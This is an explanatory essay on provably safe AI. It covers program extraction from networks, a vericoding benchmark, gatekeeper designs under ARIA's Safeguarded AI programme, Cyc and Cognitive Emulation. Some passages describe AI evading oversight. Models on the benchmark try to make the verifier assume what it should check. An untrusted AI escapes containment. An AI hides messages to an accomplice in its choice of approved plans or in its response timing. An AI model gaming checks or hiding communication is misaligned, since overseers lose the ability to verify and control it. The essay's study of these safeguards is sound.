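Here s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, and ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the method children learn at school. To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), it starts on the right, where 1 and 1 give the digit 0 and carry 1. The next column contains 1, 0 and the carry, which again give 0 and carry 1. The last column contains 0, 0 and the carry, which give 1, so the answer is 100, or 4.

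Michaud and colleagues then proved by hand, using the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. After k columns, the number written so far plus the carry times 2ᵏ equals the sum of the numbers formed by the first k digits of each input. Each column preserves this invariant because the new digit plus twice the new carry equals the column's two input digits plus the old carry. Nobody had programmed carrying into the network, yet the method extracted from it can be proved correct in a few lines.

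MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including sums of recent numbers and the motion of an object on a spring. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when the researchers gave it example inputs and outputs for each task and asked for a program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and neither solved 19 of the tasks. These figures measure only extraction, because the researchers had already dropped any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly.

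The failures included adding in bases 3 to 7, finding the largest number so far, and checking whether brackets balance. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states nearly formed a regular pattern, but noise put a few wrong entries in the table that MIPS built from them, so it found no formula, though a person could often still see the right one. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, but MIPS assumes a network has a limited set of distinct states. It failed for this reason on networks that picked the most frequent number in a list. Both problems may be fixable, but the networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and every task had an exact right answer.

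Extracted code can also be hard to read. When MIPS was run without its simplifying steps on the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, it produced a program with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With those steps, it produced one that stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are correct, but the first is hardly easier to understand than a list of weights.

Even so, the messy program has a short proof. Each step only adds and subtracts, so we can trace each input's effect separately. Each input adds its value to five consecutive outputs and then disappears from every variable. Code can therefore be easy to prove correct even when nobody can tell what it does by reading it.

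### Asking an AI for code and a proof

*Vericoding* is Tegmark's name for having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications to test how well language models do this. One describes a function that takes two numbers as lists of bits and returns their sum as a third list, which is essentially what the network in the MIPS experiment learned to do. The model writes the code and proof from the specification, and a verifier checks them. If the verifier finds errors, the model can try again, with five attempts for most tasks and ten for an especially hard set.

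The tests used nine models and three languages: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which adds verification to the programming language Rust. Dafny and Verus find many of the proof steps automatically. In Lean, whoever writes the program has to supply more of the proof.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
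| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, quotes the last column without mentioning that it pools nine models. Pooling makes sense in practice, because a developer could run all nine and keep any answer that passes the verifier. But it makes progress look faster in another comparison he gives, on the easier task of proving existing code correct. The success rate in that comparison rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, but the first figure is for one model and the second is for the pool. The best single model reached 89%.

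Part of the difference between languages comes from what the proofs must cover. In Verus, the model must handle numbers that grow too large for the machine, the problem that broke the min program on 32-bit hardware. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do worst in Lean because their Lean training was mostly on mathematics, not software. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores almost certainly understate what AI can do now. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 are one sign of this, though Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of the manuscripts' Lean versions lists its review status as unchecked.

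A typical solution in the benchmark takes fewer than 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. Real software is much larger, and its parts depend on one another. Tegmark said in his talk that his group was verifying Signal, which he expected to be the first formally verified messaging app. Verifying Signal would be a much better test of whether AI can make proofs practical for software that people use. Even a complete proof of the app wouldn't protect messages from spyware that reads the phone's screen, unless the proof also covered the phone.

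Specifications were a problem even for these short programs. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier will correctly accept the proof. The models sometimes gave trivial answers of this kind. The researchers also had to block attempts to cheat, such as adding a command that makes the verifier assume what it is supposed to check.

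### Would a more intelligent system explain more of what it knows?

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. He points out that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He thinks a superintelligence would be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code.

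This argument has some merit. People could catch a ball long before anyone could write the equations for its path, and science has since turned many such skills into explicit rules. An AI could have advantages scientists lack, since it could read all its own weights and run millions of experiments on copies of itself. MIPS shows that even a simple automatic method can sometimes recover an exact algorithm. A system that understood networks far better than people do might recover many more.

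But the comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for a general rule. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, yet the most brilliant people are no better than anyone else at writing down how they do it. Greater intelligence may also add knowledge faster than the ability to explain it. Suppose one system has 100 skills and can write programs for 20 of them, while another has 10,000 and can write programs for 1,500. The second can explain 75 times as many skills, but only 15% of its total, compared with 20% for the first.

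Some skills may have no short program. Most tables of yes-or-no answers have no program much shorter than the table itself. There are 2ⁿ different tables with n entries, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than such a table, so fewer than one table in a million can be shortened by that much. Useful skills are not random tables, and some, like addition, have tiny programs. Recognising faces and understanding speech probably lie in between, with some general rules and a vast number of particular details.

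If a skill does need a vast number of details, any program for it must contain them, whether a person writes it or an AI extracts it. One can always write a network as a program that lists its weights and multiplies them in the right order. That program keeps all the network's abilities, but proving anything about it is as hard as proving it about the network. The conjecture is useful only if the extracted code has a structure that makes a proof easier to find.

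Neither MIPS nor the vericoding benchmark tests whether more intelligent systems explain themselves better. MIPS applies the same fixed method to every network. The benchmark's tasks have specifications written by people and can usually be solved with well-known algorithms, so they don't test whether models can export skills that nobody knows how to program. A better test would have successive generations of models write programs, and measure how well each model's programs reproduce its own performance at, say, recognising speech.

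The proposal may also stall because there is no specification to check the code against. Nobody has defined what makes a photograph show a cat, so the only available standard for a cat recogniser might be agreement with the network or with a set of labelled pictures. An AI therefore couldn't prove that the code recognises cats. It could still prove that the code never crashes or never sends the pictures to anyone else, which would be enough for some purposes.

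### Safe tools and a safe superintelligence

Tegmark's proposal could produce two very different things, one of which is a set of controllable tools. In his talk he suggests using powerful networks to create these tools and not deploying the networks themselves. If a scientist invented a new way to steer a rocket to a space station, he says, people would ask for the algorithm as code and verify it instead of putting the scientist on board to steer. An AI could also write such a program, and engineers could prove that it keeps the rocket within a safe corridor, given a model of how the rocket moves. Many of these tools could outperform people without being superintelligent.

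But the proof would cover only the steering program, and the program's writer could still be an opaque learned system running in a laboratory. If that system escaped or persuaded its operators to let it out, verifying the rocket would not protect anyone. Developers would need another way to contain the system, and containment can fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did in July 2026.

An untrusted author can also put things into the tool that the specification doesn't forbid. A properly written specification for sorting allows only one correct output for each list, but a requirement to stay within a corridor allows countless routes. An AI writing the program might choose a route over a military base and have the program take photographs there. People have to trust the author more when the specification leaves more choices open.

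The 2023 paper sets a more ambitious goal, that any general AI people deploy would itself be code with a proof of safety. Its developers would have to extract the ability to reason, plan and learn in unfamiliar situations, as well as separate skills. They would also have to specify requirements such as never lying or never inventing a biological weapon, two examples that Tegmark and Omohundro list. Such an AI would be much harder to specify than verified software such as seL4 because it would do much more.

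A verified superintelligence would also be hard to keep verified as it learns. The rule for gradient descent is short, and engineers could prove that a program carries it out correctly. But if the superintelligence used that program to learn about the world, it would soon depend on billions of new trained numbers, and the proof would establish little about how those numbers make it behave. To remain verified in any stronger sense, it would have to turn what it learns into code and prove that code correct before acting on it, much like a machine that proves each of its own rewrites. It could not use skills that it can learn only as trained numbers, unless it could prove that whatever those numbers produce meets the specification.

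## Proving the outputs instead of the system: the Safeguarded AI programme

If a reliable check stood between a trained network and the world, nobody would have to prove anything about the network's weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs that work this way. An untrusted AI system proposes an action, a plan or a piece of software. A gatekeeper lets the proposal through only if there is a proof that its effects, according to a world model, meet a specification.

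In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the design by his co-author Nora Ammann, Omohundro explained why the gatekeeper sits outside the network. He agreed that the methods for proving properties of small networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers. With a gatekeeper, the large model can use any computation, provided it supplies both a solution and a proof.

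The design depends on the world being easier to describe than the system that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well. They accept that only experience can show whether the same is true in other fields.

### One plan for a small power grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses electricity as one of its main examples. Grid operators keep spare power stations running at part load in case something fails, and they keep a lot in reserve because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. Dalrymple says balancing supply and demand costs Britain's grid operator over £3 billion a year. An AI might do it more cheaply, but a mistake could cut off power to a city.

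Suppose a town has solar panels, two gas generators that can each supply up to 40 megawatts (MW), and a full battery that can supply 40 MW for an hour. The specification is that the chance of a power shortage in the next hour must be at most 1 in 10,000. According to the world model, demand stays between 90 and 100 MW and the panels supply between 20 and 30 MW. Each generator has at most a 1 in 200 chance of breaking down during the hour, independently of the other.

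The AI proposes to run both generators as needed and hold the battery in reserve. In the worst case demand is 100 MW and the panels supply 20, so the generators and battery must supply 80. If one generator breaks down, the other and the battery can still supply exactly 80 MW until the hour ends. A shortage is possible only if both generators break down:

$$P(\text{shortage}) \le \frac{1}{200}\times\frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

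This is below the limit, so the gatekeeper approves the plan.

Suppose the AI proposes to sell three quarters of the battery's charge because the price is high. If either generator breaks down early in the hour, the remaining charge may last only fifteen minutes. The chance of at least one breakdown can be almost 1 in 100, so no valid proof can establish the required bound, and the gatekeeper refuses the proposal. It would refuse whether the AI made an honest mistake or wanted a blackout, and whether the AI is a transformer with a trillion weights or a program an engineer wrote by hand.

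*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives AI systems of roughly human ability much of the work of writing the world model and finding the proofs. Some would help experts write the model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Other AI systems would search for proofs, and a small program that engineers had verified would check the proofs. The system behind the gatekeeper could be far more intelligent than people.

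The plan also covers cases where the AI proposes a whole controller that will run by itself. Developers would train a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify, then prove that this network keeps the risk within the bound. Opacity matters again here because the proof has to deal with the network's weights. But the network can be small, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can already prove some small controllers safe. Ammann says the approach does not seek guarantees about large AI models.

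### Models that allow more than can happen

The world model of the town doesn't predict how much electricity people will use. It gives a range, and the proof holds for every value in it. A model of this kind is a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For any action a,

$$\text{Real}(a)\subseteq\text{Model}(a)$$

where Real(a) is the set of outcomes that could follow in the world and Model(a) is the set that the model allows. If every outcome in the larger set is safe, every outcome in the smaller one is too. Chances work the same way. The model allows any breakdown rate up to 1 in 200, and the bound holds for all of them.

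A model can therefore be sound without being exact, but if its ranges are too wide, the gatekeeper may reject safe plans. With wide enough ranges, it would reject every plan. If the model allowed demand of up to 120 MW, for example, the gatekeeper would reject the plan to hold the battery in reserve, because one breakdown could then cause a shortage. The town would have to pay for a third generator even if its real demand never went above 100 MW.

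Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They put a trained simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom, and put models that experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics higher up. A gatekeeper that relied on an uninterpretable simulator would bring back the problem of opacity, because the proof would depend on the simulator's trained numbers.

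### Time limits and a fallback

A risk of 1 in 40,000 per hour adds up over the 8,760 hours in a year. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one shortage in a year is about 20%. If plans only just met the limit of 1 in 10,000 per hour, that chance would be 58%. Dalrymple mentions nuclear safety standards that often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. To match that, the grid's hourly limit would have to be about 1 in 88 million.

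The chance that the model is wrong also adds up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose someone proves that a system meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 1 in 1,000 and each step lasts an hour, this gives a lower bound of 97.6% for a day but 0.02% for a year. The true probability for a year may be much higher, but the proof provides almost no assurance over that period.

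They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. A short horizon makes the proof easier, because fewer things can happen in an hour than in a year. It also gives people a chance to correct the model. But if they never do, the risks of 8,760 hours add up just as they would under a single year-long approval.

Switching the system off doesn't always work as a safe mode, because it can leave a power grid uncontrolled or a moving car without a driver. Dalrymple's 2024 plan describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs the capable but untrusted controller with a simple fallback controller designed only to restore safety. For a grid, the fallback might start emergency generators and cut power to factories that have agreed to it. Before each action, the gatekeeper must prove that the fallback will very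 likely still be able to restore safety afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the fallback takes over immediately.

The safety argument relies on another invariant, that the fallback can restore safety from the present state. Every approved action preserves this invariant, and if the gatekeeper refuses an action, the fallback takes over while the invariant still holds. The gatekeeper therefore needs to check only a step or two ahead and doesn't have to evaluate the clever controller's long-term plan. This design allows an action only if an acceptable default will still exist afterward, whereas the output filter that Melo and colleagues propose assumes that one always exists.

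A runtime monitor also compares the model with incoming measurements. If demand reaches 103 MW, the proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over. The fallback needs its own world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest should make weaker assumptions. The town's fallback might work for any demand up to 130 MW. The monitor will still miss anything its sensors don't measure, and it may react too late to a fault that spreads within seconds.

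### Messages hidden in approved plans

An AI can also send messages through the choices that a specification leaves open. If 1,024 different plans for the next hour would all pass the gatekeeper, the AI can send ten bits of information to an accomplice who watches the grid by picking one of those plans. In a day it can send 240 bits, enough for about thirty characters of text.

Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. This suits problems with a single right answer. For the grid, designers could ask for the cheapest safe plan and add a fixed rule for ties, but proving that no safe plan is cheaper is usually much harder than proving that one plan is safe. Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice of solution can carry. A commenter on her reply points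 out that an AI could send information through how long it takes to answer, so the gatekeeper would have to control the timing too.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson thinks that designs like this will not provide strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most. His main objection is that a proof covers only a simplified model of the world. The bound of 1 in 40,000, for example, assumes that the generators break down independently. If both draw on the same gas pipeline, one leak can stop them both and cut the town's power. The original proof would still be valid for its model, but the best bound anyone could prove with the pipeline included would be 1 in 200, which is fifty times the permitted risk.

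Ammann replies that the model must be sound but need not be complete, and that monitors and fallbacks can deal with some of its mistakes. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A gatekeeper's designers at least write theirs down, so an engineer who knows about the pipeline can see the independence assumption and object to it. She also rejects the choice between complete certainty and rough estimates, because one can prove a bound on a probability.

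The figure of 1 in 200 would still come from breakdown records, and no proof can show that next year's breakdowns will resemble last year's. Dickson is right that this isn't a guarantee about the world. But imperfect models have made engineering much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

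The comparison with bridges is imperfect because a powerful AI searching for the cheapest plan may well find mistakes in the model, whereas the wind on a bridge doesn't depend on the engineer's mistakes. If the model leaves out the shared pipeline, plans that rely heavily on both generators look safer than they are, and the search will favour them when they are also cheap. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that a specification based on a rough measure of harm can work in normal situations but fail once a system optimises against it. A gatekeeper may therefore need a more accurate model than ordinary engineering does.

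Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the present state of the world in enough detail. He mentions that a map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete measurements. Dalrymple's plan requires a proof that covers a family of starting conditions, so the town's gatekeeper doesn't need to know which kettles are on. This reply works only when the details make little difference to the outcome, and Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chaotic systems, where tiny differences quickly grow into large ones.

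Dickson's other main point is that success with software proves little about physical events. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on such missions. Ammann agrees that existing verified systems are simpler than those she has in mind and took a great deal of labour, but she expects AI to make modelling much faster. Her example of a useful physical model is the simulation Google DeepMind used to train a table-tennis robot. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and a rough version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But she notes that nobody had certified how large the model's errors could be. A robot can miss plenty of balls and still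 win, so this is weak evidence that anyone could build a model sound enough for a proof.

As a more general reason for optimism, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such an ability would mean sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can model only what matters to that plan, while the gatekeeper's model has to cover every way in which an approved action could do harm. The AI's own understanding of the world might also consist of trained parameters that nobody can audit.

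DNA synthesis machines show how much depends on the choice of specification. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a whole human body. Ammann suggests checking the virus's proteins against those on the surface of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins could get it into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This check overapproximates the danger of infection, so it would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would miss other kinds of harm, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin. In Omohundro's version, which needs far less biology, a safety board lists the permitted sequences and engineers prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof covers only the machine, which the engineers designed, so the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

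### Harm that works through people

The same way of avoiding a model of people does not work when an AI's output is advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose a model that allows a set of possible behaviours, and a proof that covers all of them. This works for the town, where a range of 90 to 100 MW covers almost anything people might do with their appliances.

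This approach works badly for a chatbot. If the world model places no limits on how readers might react, any message could lead to harm, and the gatekeeper would have to refuse them all. For it to approve even one message, the designers must rule out some reactions. Nobody has a sound basis for doing that, especially if the AI understands its readers better than the designers do. A commenter on Ammann's reply suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by messages shorter than some number of bits, but acknowledged that no one knows that number.

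Dalrymple's 2024 plan contains a specification that might seem to help, because it counts only the harm that the AI adds:

$$P(\text{someone is harmed who would be unharmed if the AI did nothing}) < 10^{-4}$$

Harm that a reader would have done anyway no longer counts against the message. But the gatekeeper now has to predict what the reader would have done without the message, which is no easier than predicting what the reader will do after seeing it. For the grid, the comparison also means that a controller meets the specification even if it allows a blackout that would have happened had it done nothing.

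Ammann accepts much of this. She recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research, but does not think it is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual behaviour unless people's actions average out over a large population. Her defence also does not extend to every possible superintelligence. It assumes an AI that may be able to escape and copy itself, but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A model based on known physics could not rule out effects that known physics doesn't include.

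One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up. Verified software and better-protected power and water supplies would leave a rogue AI fewer ways to do damage. That is a good reason to build them, but it doesn't make a general AI safe to use. Someone who needs open-ended advice would have to do without it or get it from a system with no gatekeeper.

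A hand-written proposer would face these difficulties too, because none of them comes from training. If it were transparent, though, people might be able to check its reasons as well as its proposals.

### What happened to ARIA's £59 million

ARIA set out to test the design through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The Next Web (2024) reported in April that the agency would spend £59 million on it. Dalrymple divided the programme into three tracks: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to adapt leading AI models to those tools, and applications. By the end, he wanted it to demonstrate AI performing better and more robustly than existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

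He also hoped the demonstration would persuade scientists that gatekeepers work, which might lead rival powers to agree to use the most advanced AI only behind them. In his simplified model of their choices, such an agreement could hold if gatekeepers made the world safe enough from rogue AI in under fifteen years and the gatekept systems provided more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime. The agreement would still have to keep everyone from using unrestricted AI.

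In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed were going to arrive anyway, and that he would probably not have selected any team.

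The agency then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. It had wanted to show that there was a much safer way to deploy AI than offering general access through a chat service. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from an AI that people can also use without it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan depended on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong.

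Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In May 2026 she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves £18 million from machine learning to the tools. It describes timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient. The applications start with cybersecurity. Systems with a main controller, a monitor and a fallback remain a later goal, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. AI systems are supposed to help write models and proofs, but Ammann lists how much they can contribute as an open question, because it still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

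HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent from cybersecurity. Its engineers put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, among them a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that the components held up under sustained attack by expert testers. This is evidence that a software proof can prevent physical harm when the danger comes through software, even without a proof that the helicopter would never crash. Similarly, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

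ARIA cancelled the main demonstrations before anyone had tried them, citing the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so its change of direction is not evidence that gatekeepers for physical systems are impossible. But the programme has also not provided the evidence that its founders wanted. The work on physical systems that ARIA funded before the change is mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid, with the gatekeeper workflow among its aims. Its two listed results from 2026 are a method for coordinating many devices and a way for data centres to help stabilise the grid, and the project's summary doesn't mention a safety proof for either.

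The shift to software fits Dickson's view that proofs are much easier for software than for the physical world, although Dalrymple explained the shift by saying that feedback comes faster. A funding call that stayed open until July 2026 asked some teams to build and verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and others to attack them. Their work should show how far AI has extended the kind of proof that seL4's developers completed in 2009. However, most of these proofs will need a model of a computer and its attackers, which is much easier to write than a model of a town.

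## Intelligence written by hand: Cyc and Cognitive Emulation

If people wrote every part of an AI for a reason they could state, others could check its reasoning as well as its output. The best-known attempt to build a general intelligence this way is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and later developed at the company Cycorp. Lenat set out to write down common sense, the knowledge that people rarely state because everyone already has it. Few books mention that a horse keeps the same head all its life, but a program that doesn't know this can misread a story about a horse.

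Cyc stores each piece of knowledge as a sentence in a formal logic called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the rule that people love their children as an example. In slightly simplified notation it is:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\mathrm{Person}(x)\wedge\mathrm{parent}(x,y)\Rightarrow\mathrm{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

Programs called reasoners derive new sentences by combining sentences such as "For any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y."

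### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks Cyc whether the person is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is one of a person's children and people love their children, so the person loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people who see an event know who did what, so the person knows what she has accomplished. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and they smile when something makes them happy. The person must therefore be smiling, which contradicts the assumption. Cyc answers yes, and it can print the whole chain of reasoning in stilted but readable English.

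The logic is sound, but the rules hold only by default. Some parents don't love their children, and some people cry when they are happy. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, which are riskier because each extra rule might have an exception.

Arguments can also conflict. Suppose Cyc has one rule that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home and another that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque at home. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language and ranks the one for Basque higher because its rule is more specific. But most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so that answer would probably be wrong. Anyone who knows the city could find the faulty rule and correct it, whereas a trained network has no written rule to correct.

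### Forty years of writing rules

Cycorp's staff found many of their rules by reading ordinary text and asking what its author had taken for granted. For example, if a horse enters a barn while "its head" is wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but that it would refer to the barn if the phrase were "its roof", because horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each rule as general as they could. Once Cyc had biologists' classification of living things, a single rule made it treat two kinds as separate unless one was a subtype of the other. For 10,000 kinds, this replaced about a hundred million rules such as "no moose is a mouse".

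Even with such shortcuts, Cyc took about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). That is eighty times the labour that went into the seL4 kernel and its proof. A bigger staff would probably not have sped up the work. In Cycorp's experiments, larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

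Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's customers, which used it for purposes such as detecting insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the clinic that would let doctors search for patients suitable for a study by typing a request in English. The system was meant to give a chain of reasoning for each patient it selected.

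Lenat predicted in 1984 that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. But Liu finds no evidence that it ever became generally intelligent and thinks Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* also suggests that Cyc may have had little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system.

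Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc but concede that it often knows too little, understands English less well than a chatbot and runs too slowly. They also doubt that English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Cyc's formal language, CycL, is meant to be about as expressive as English, so it probably couldn't express these things either.

Cyc is only one project, and its staff did most of the work before AI could help them much. Its 2,000 person-years of careful writing were not enough, but we can't infer from this how much would be.

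### Whether readable rules make a predictable system

Cyc records every rule it uses and where the rule came from, so people can audit any answer after they get it, but a proof of safety has to cover every answer in advance. Readable rules help less with such a proof because Cyc's conclusions depend on how tens of millions of rules interact. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and that a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions, too many for anyone to read.

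Default rules add a further difficulty because new information can reverse an old answer in Cyc, whereas a new axiom in ordinary logic never invalidates an old theorem. For example, teachers by default spend most of the day sitting down, but gym teachers don't, unless they are recovering from an injury. Designers who had proved something about Cyc's answers might therefore have to prove it again after adding a rule, even a true one. Melo and colleagues' plan to build AI from proven parts requires combining the parts in ways that preserve the proven property, which adding default rules doesn't generally do.

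Cyc can also miss conclusions that its rules support. Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. CycL is so expressive that a general search takes far too long. Cycorp's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the company switched it off around 2013.

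Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them works out chains of locations in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc also stops searching when it runs out of time, so its failure to find an argument that a drug is dangerous doesn't show that the drug is safe. Many reasoners keep their own copies of Cyc's knowledge in formats suited to their tasks, so a proof about Cyc's answers would also have to show that these copies agree with the original rules.

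Designers could still put a simple filter on Cyc's output and prove that the filter works, as they could for a neural network. Proving that Cyc meets a specification such as "never recommend a harmful treatment" is much harder, because it depends on whether millions of rules are true and how they interact, and training causes neither of these problems in Cyc.

### Cognitive Emulation

Lenat wanted Cyc to know everything that people take for granted. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, instead proposes building systems that reason much as people do and limiting their abilities to a roughly human range. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons that a human player is. Its reasoning would have to match a person's, but it would not have to copy the brain's neurons.

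Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. The proposal allows some Magic, including neural networks, but designers should use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. The company compares this with the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code as "unsafe" if it bypasses the usual memory checks. A system that checks invoices, for example, might use a small network to read the total from a scan and ordinary code to compare it with the order. An auditor could read the comparison code and concentrate on testing the network.

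The proposal sets goals but doesn't specify what counts as a human-like step of reasoning or how to measure whether a system has left the human range. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. It didn't promise a proof of safety. It hoped existing laws and institutions could cope with machines that have human abilities, since people have long experience of what those abilities can do. A commenter on the proposal doubts this, pointing out that people don't even know how to build a corporation whose leaders behave well.

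Limiting each system to human ability also doesn't limit what many of them could do together. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that anyone who could build one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them at superhuman speed. They could share everything they learned. A specification would have to cover the whole group, even if an auditor could follow every step each member took.

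Conjecture later described a plan to train language models for narrow, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, as components in software that automates ordinary work. In December 2024, it published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. As of 2026, there seems to be no published test showing that such a system stays within a human range. A proof about such a system would also have to treat its language models as untrusted parts, since they are opaque too. One reader of the original proposal warned that, unlike Conjecture's interpretability work, the proposal would have an impact only if the company was extraordinarily successful.

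### The bitter lesson

Conjecture concedes that its approach is a slower way to reach general AI, and the history of the field suggests that it could be much slower. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly made early gains by building human knowledge into their systems, but methods that made better use of computation later overtook those systems. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge about words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later did better still.

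Sutton's lesson doesn't always favour opaque systems. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. People wrote its search procedure, and they could in principle have proved that all its moves would be legal, even though they didn't know which moves it would choose. A system can therefore be both powerful and engineered, at least when somebody can state the rules and what counts as winning. Outside games, a search also needs a model of the world to predict what each action will do.

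Sutton thinks people should not try to write such a model. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says that developers should build in only the methods for discovering them. Verifying those methods would establish little about the knowledge they produce, as with gradient descent.

### A world model too large to label

Byrnes thinks that a general intelligence needs a model of the world that includes everything from the usual colour of tyres to which inequality to try on a maths problem. He expects such a model to have millions, billions or trillions of unnamed parts that an algorithm has inferred from data, even if it consists of logical rules or probabilities with no neural network.

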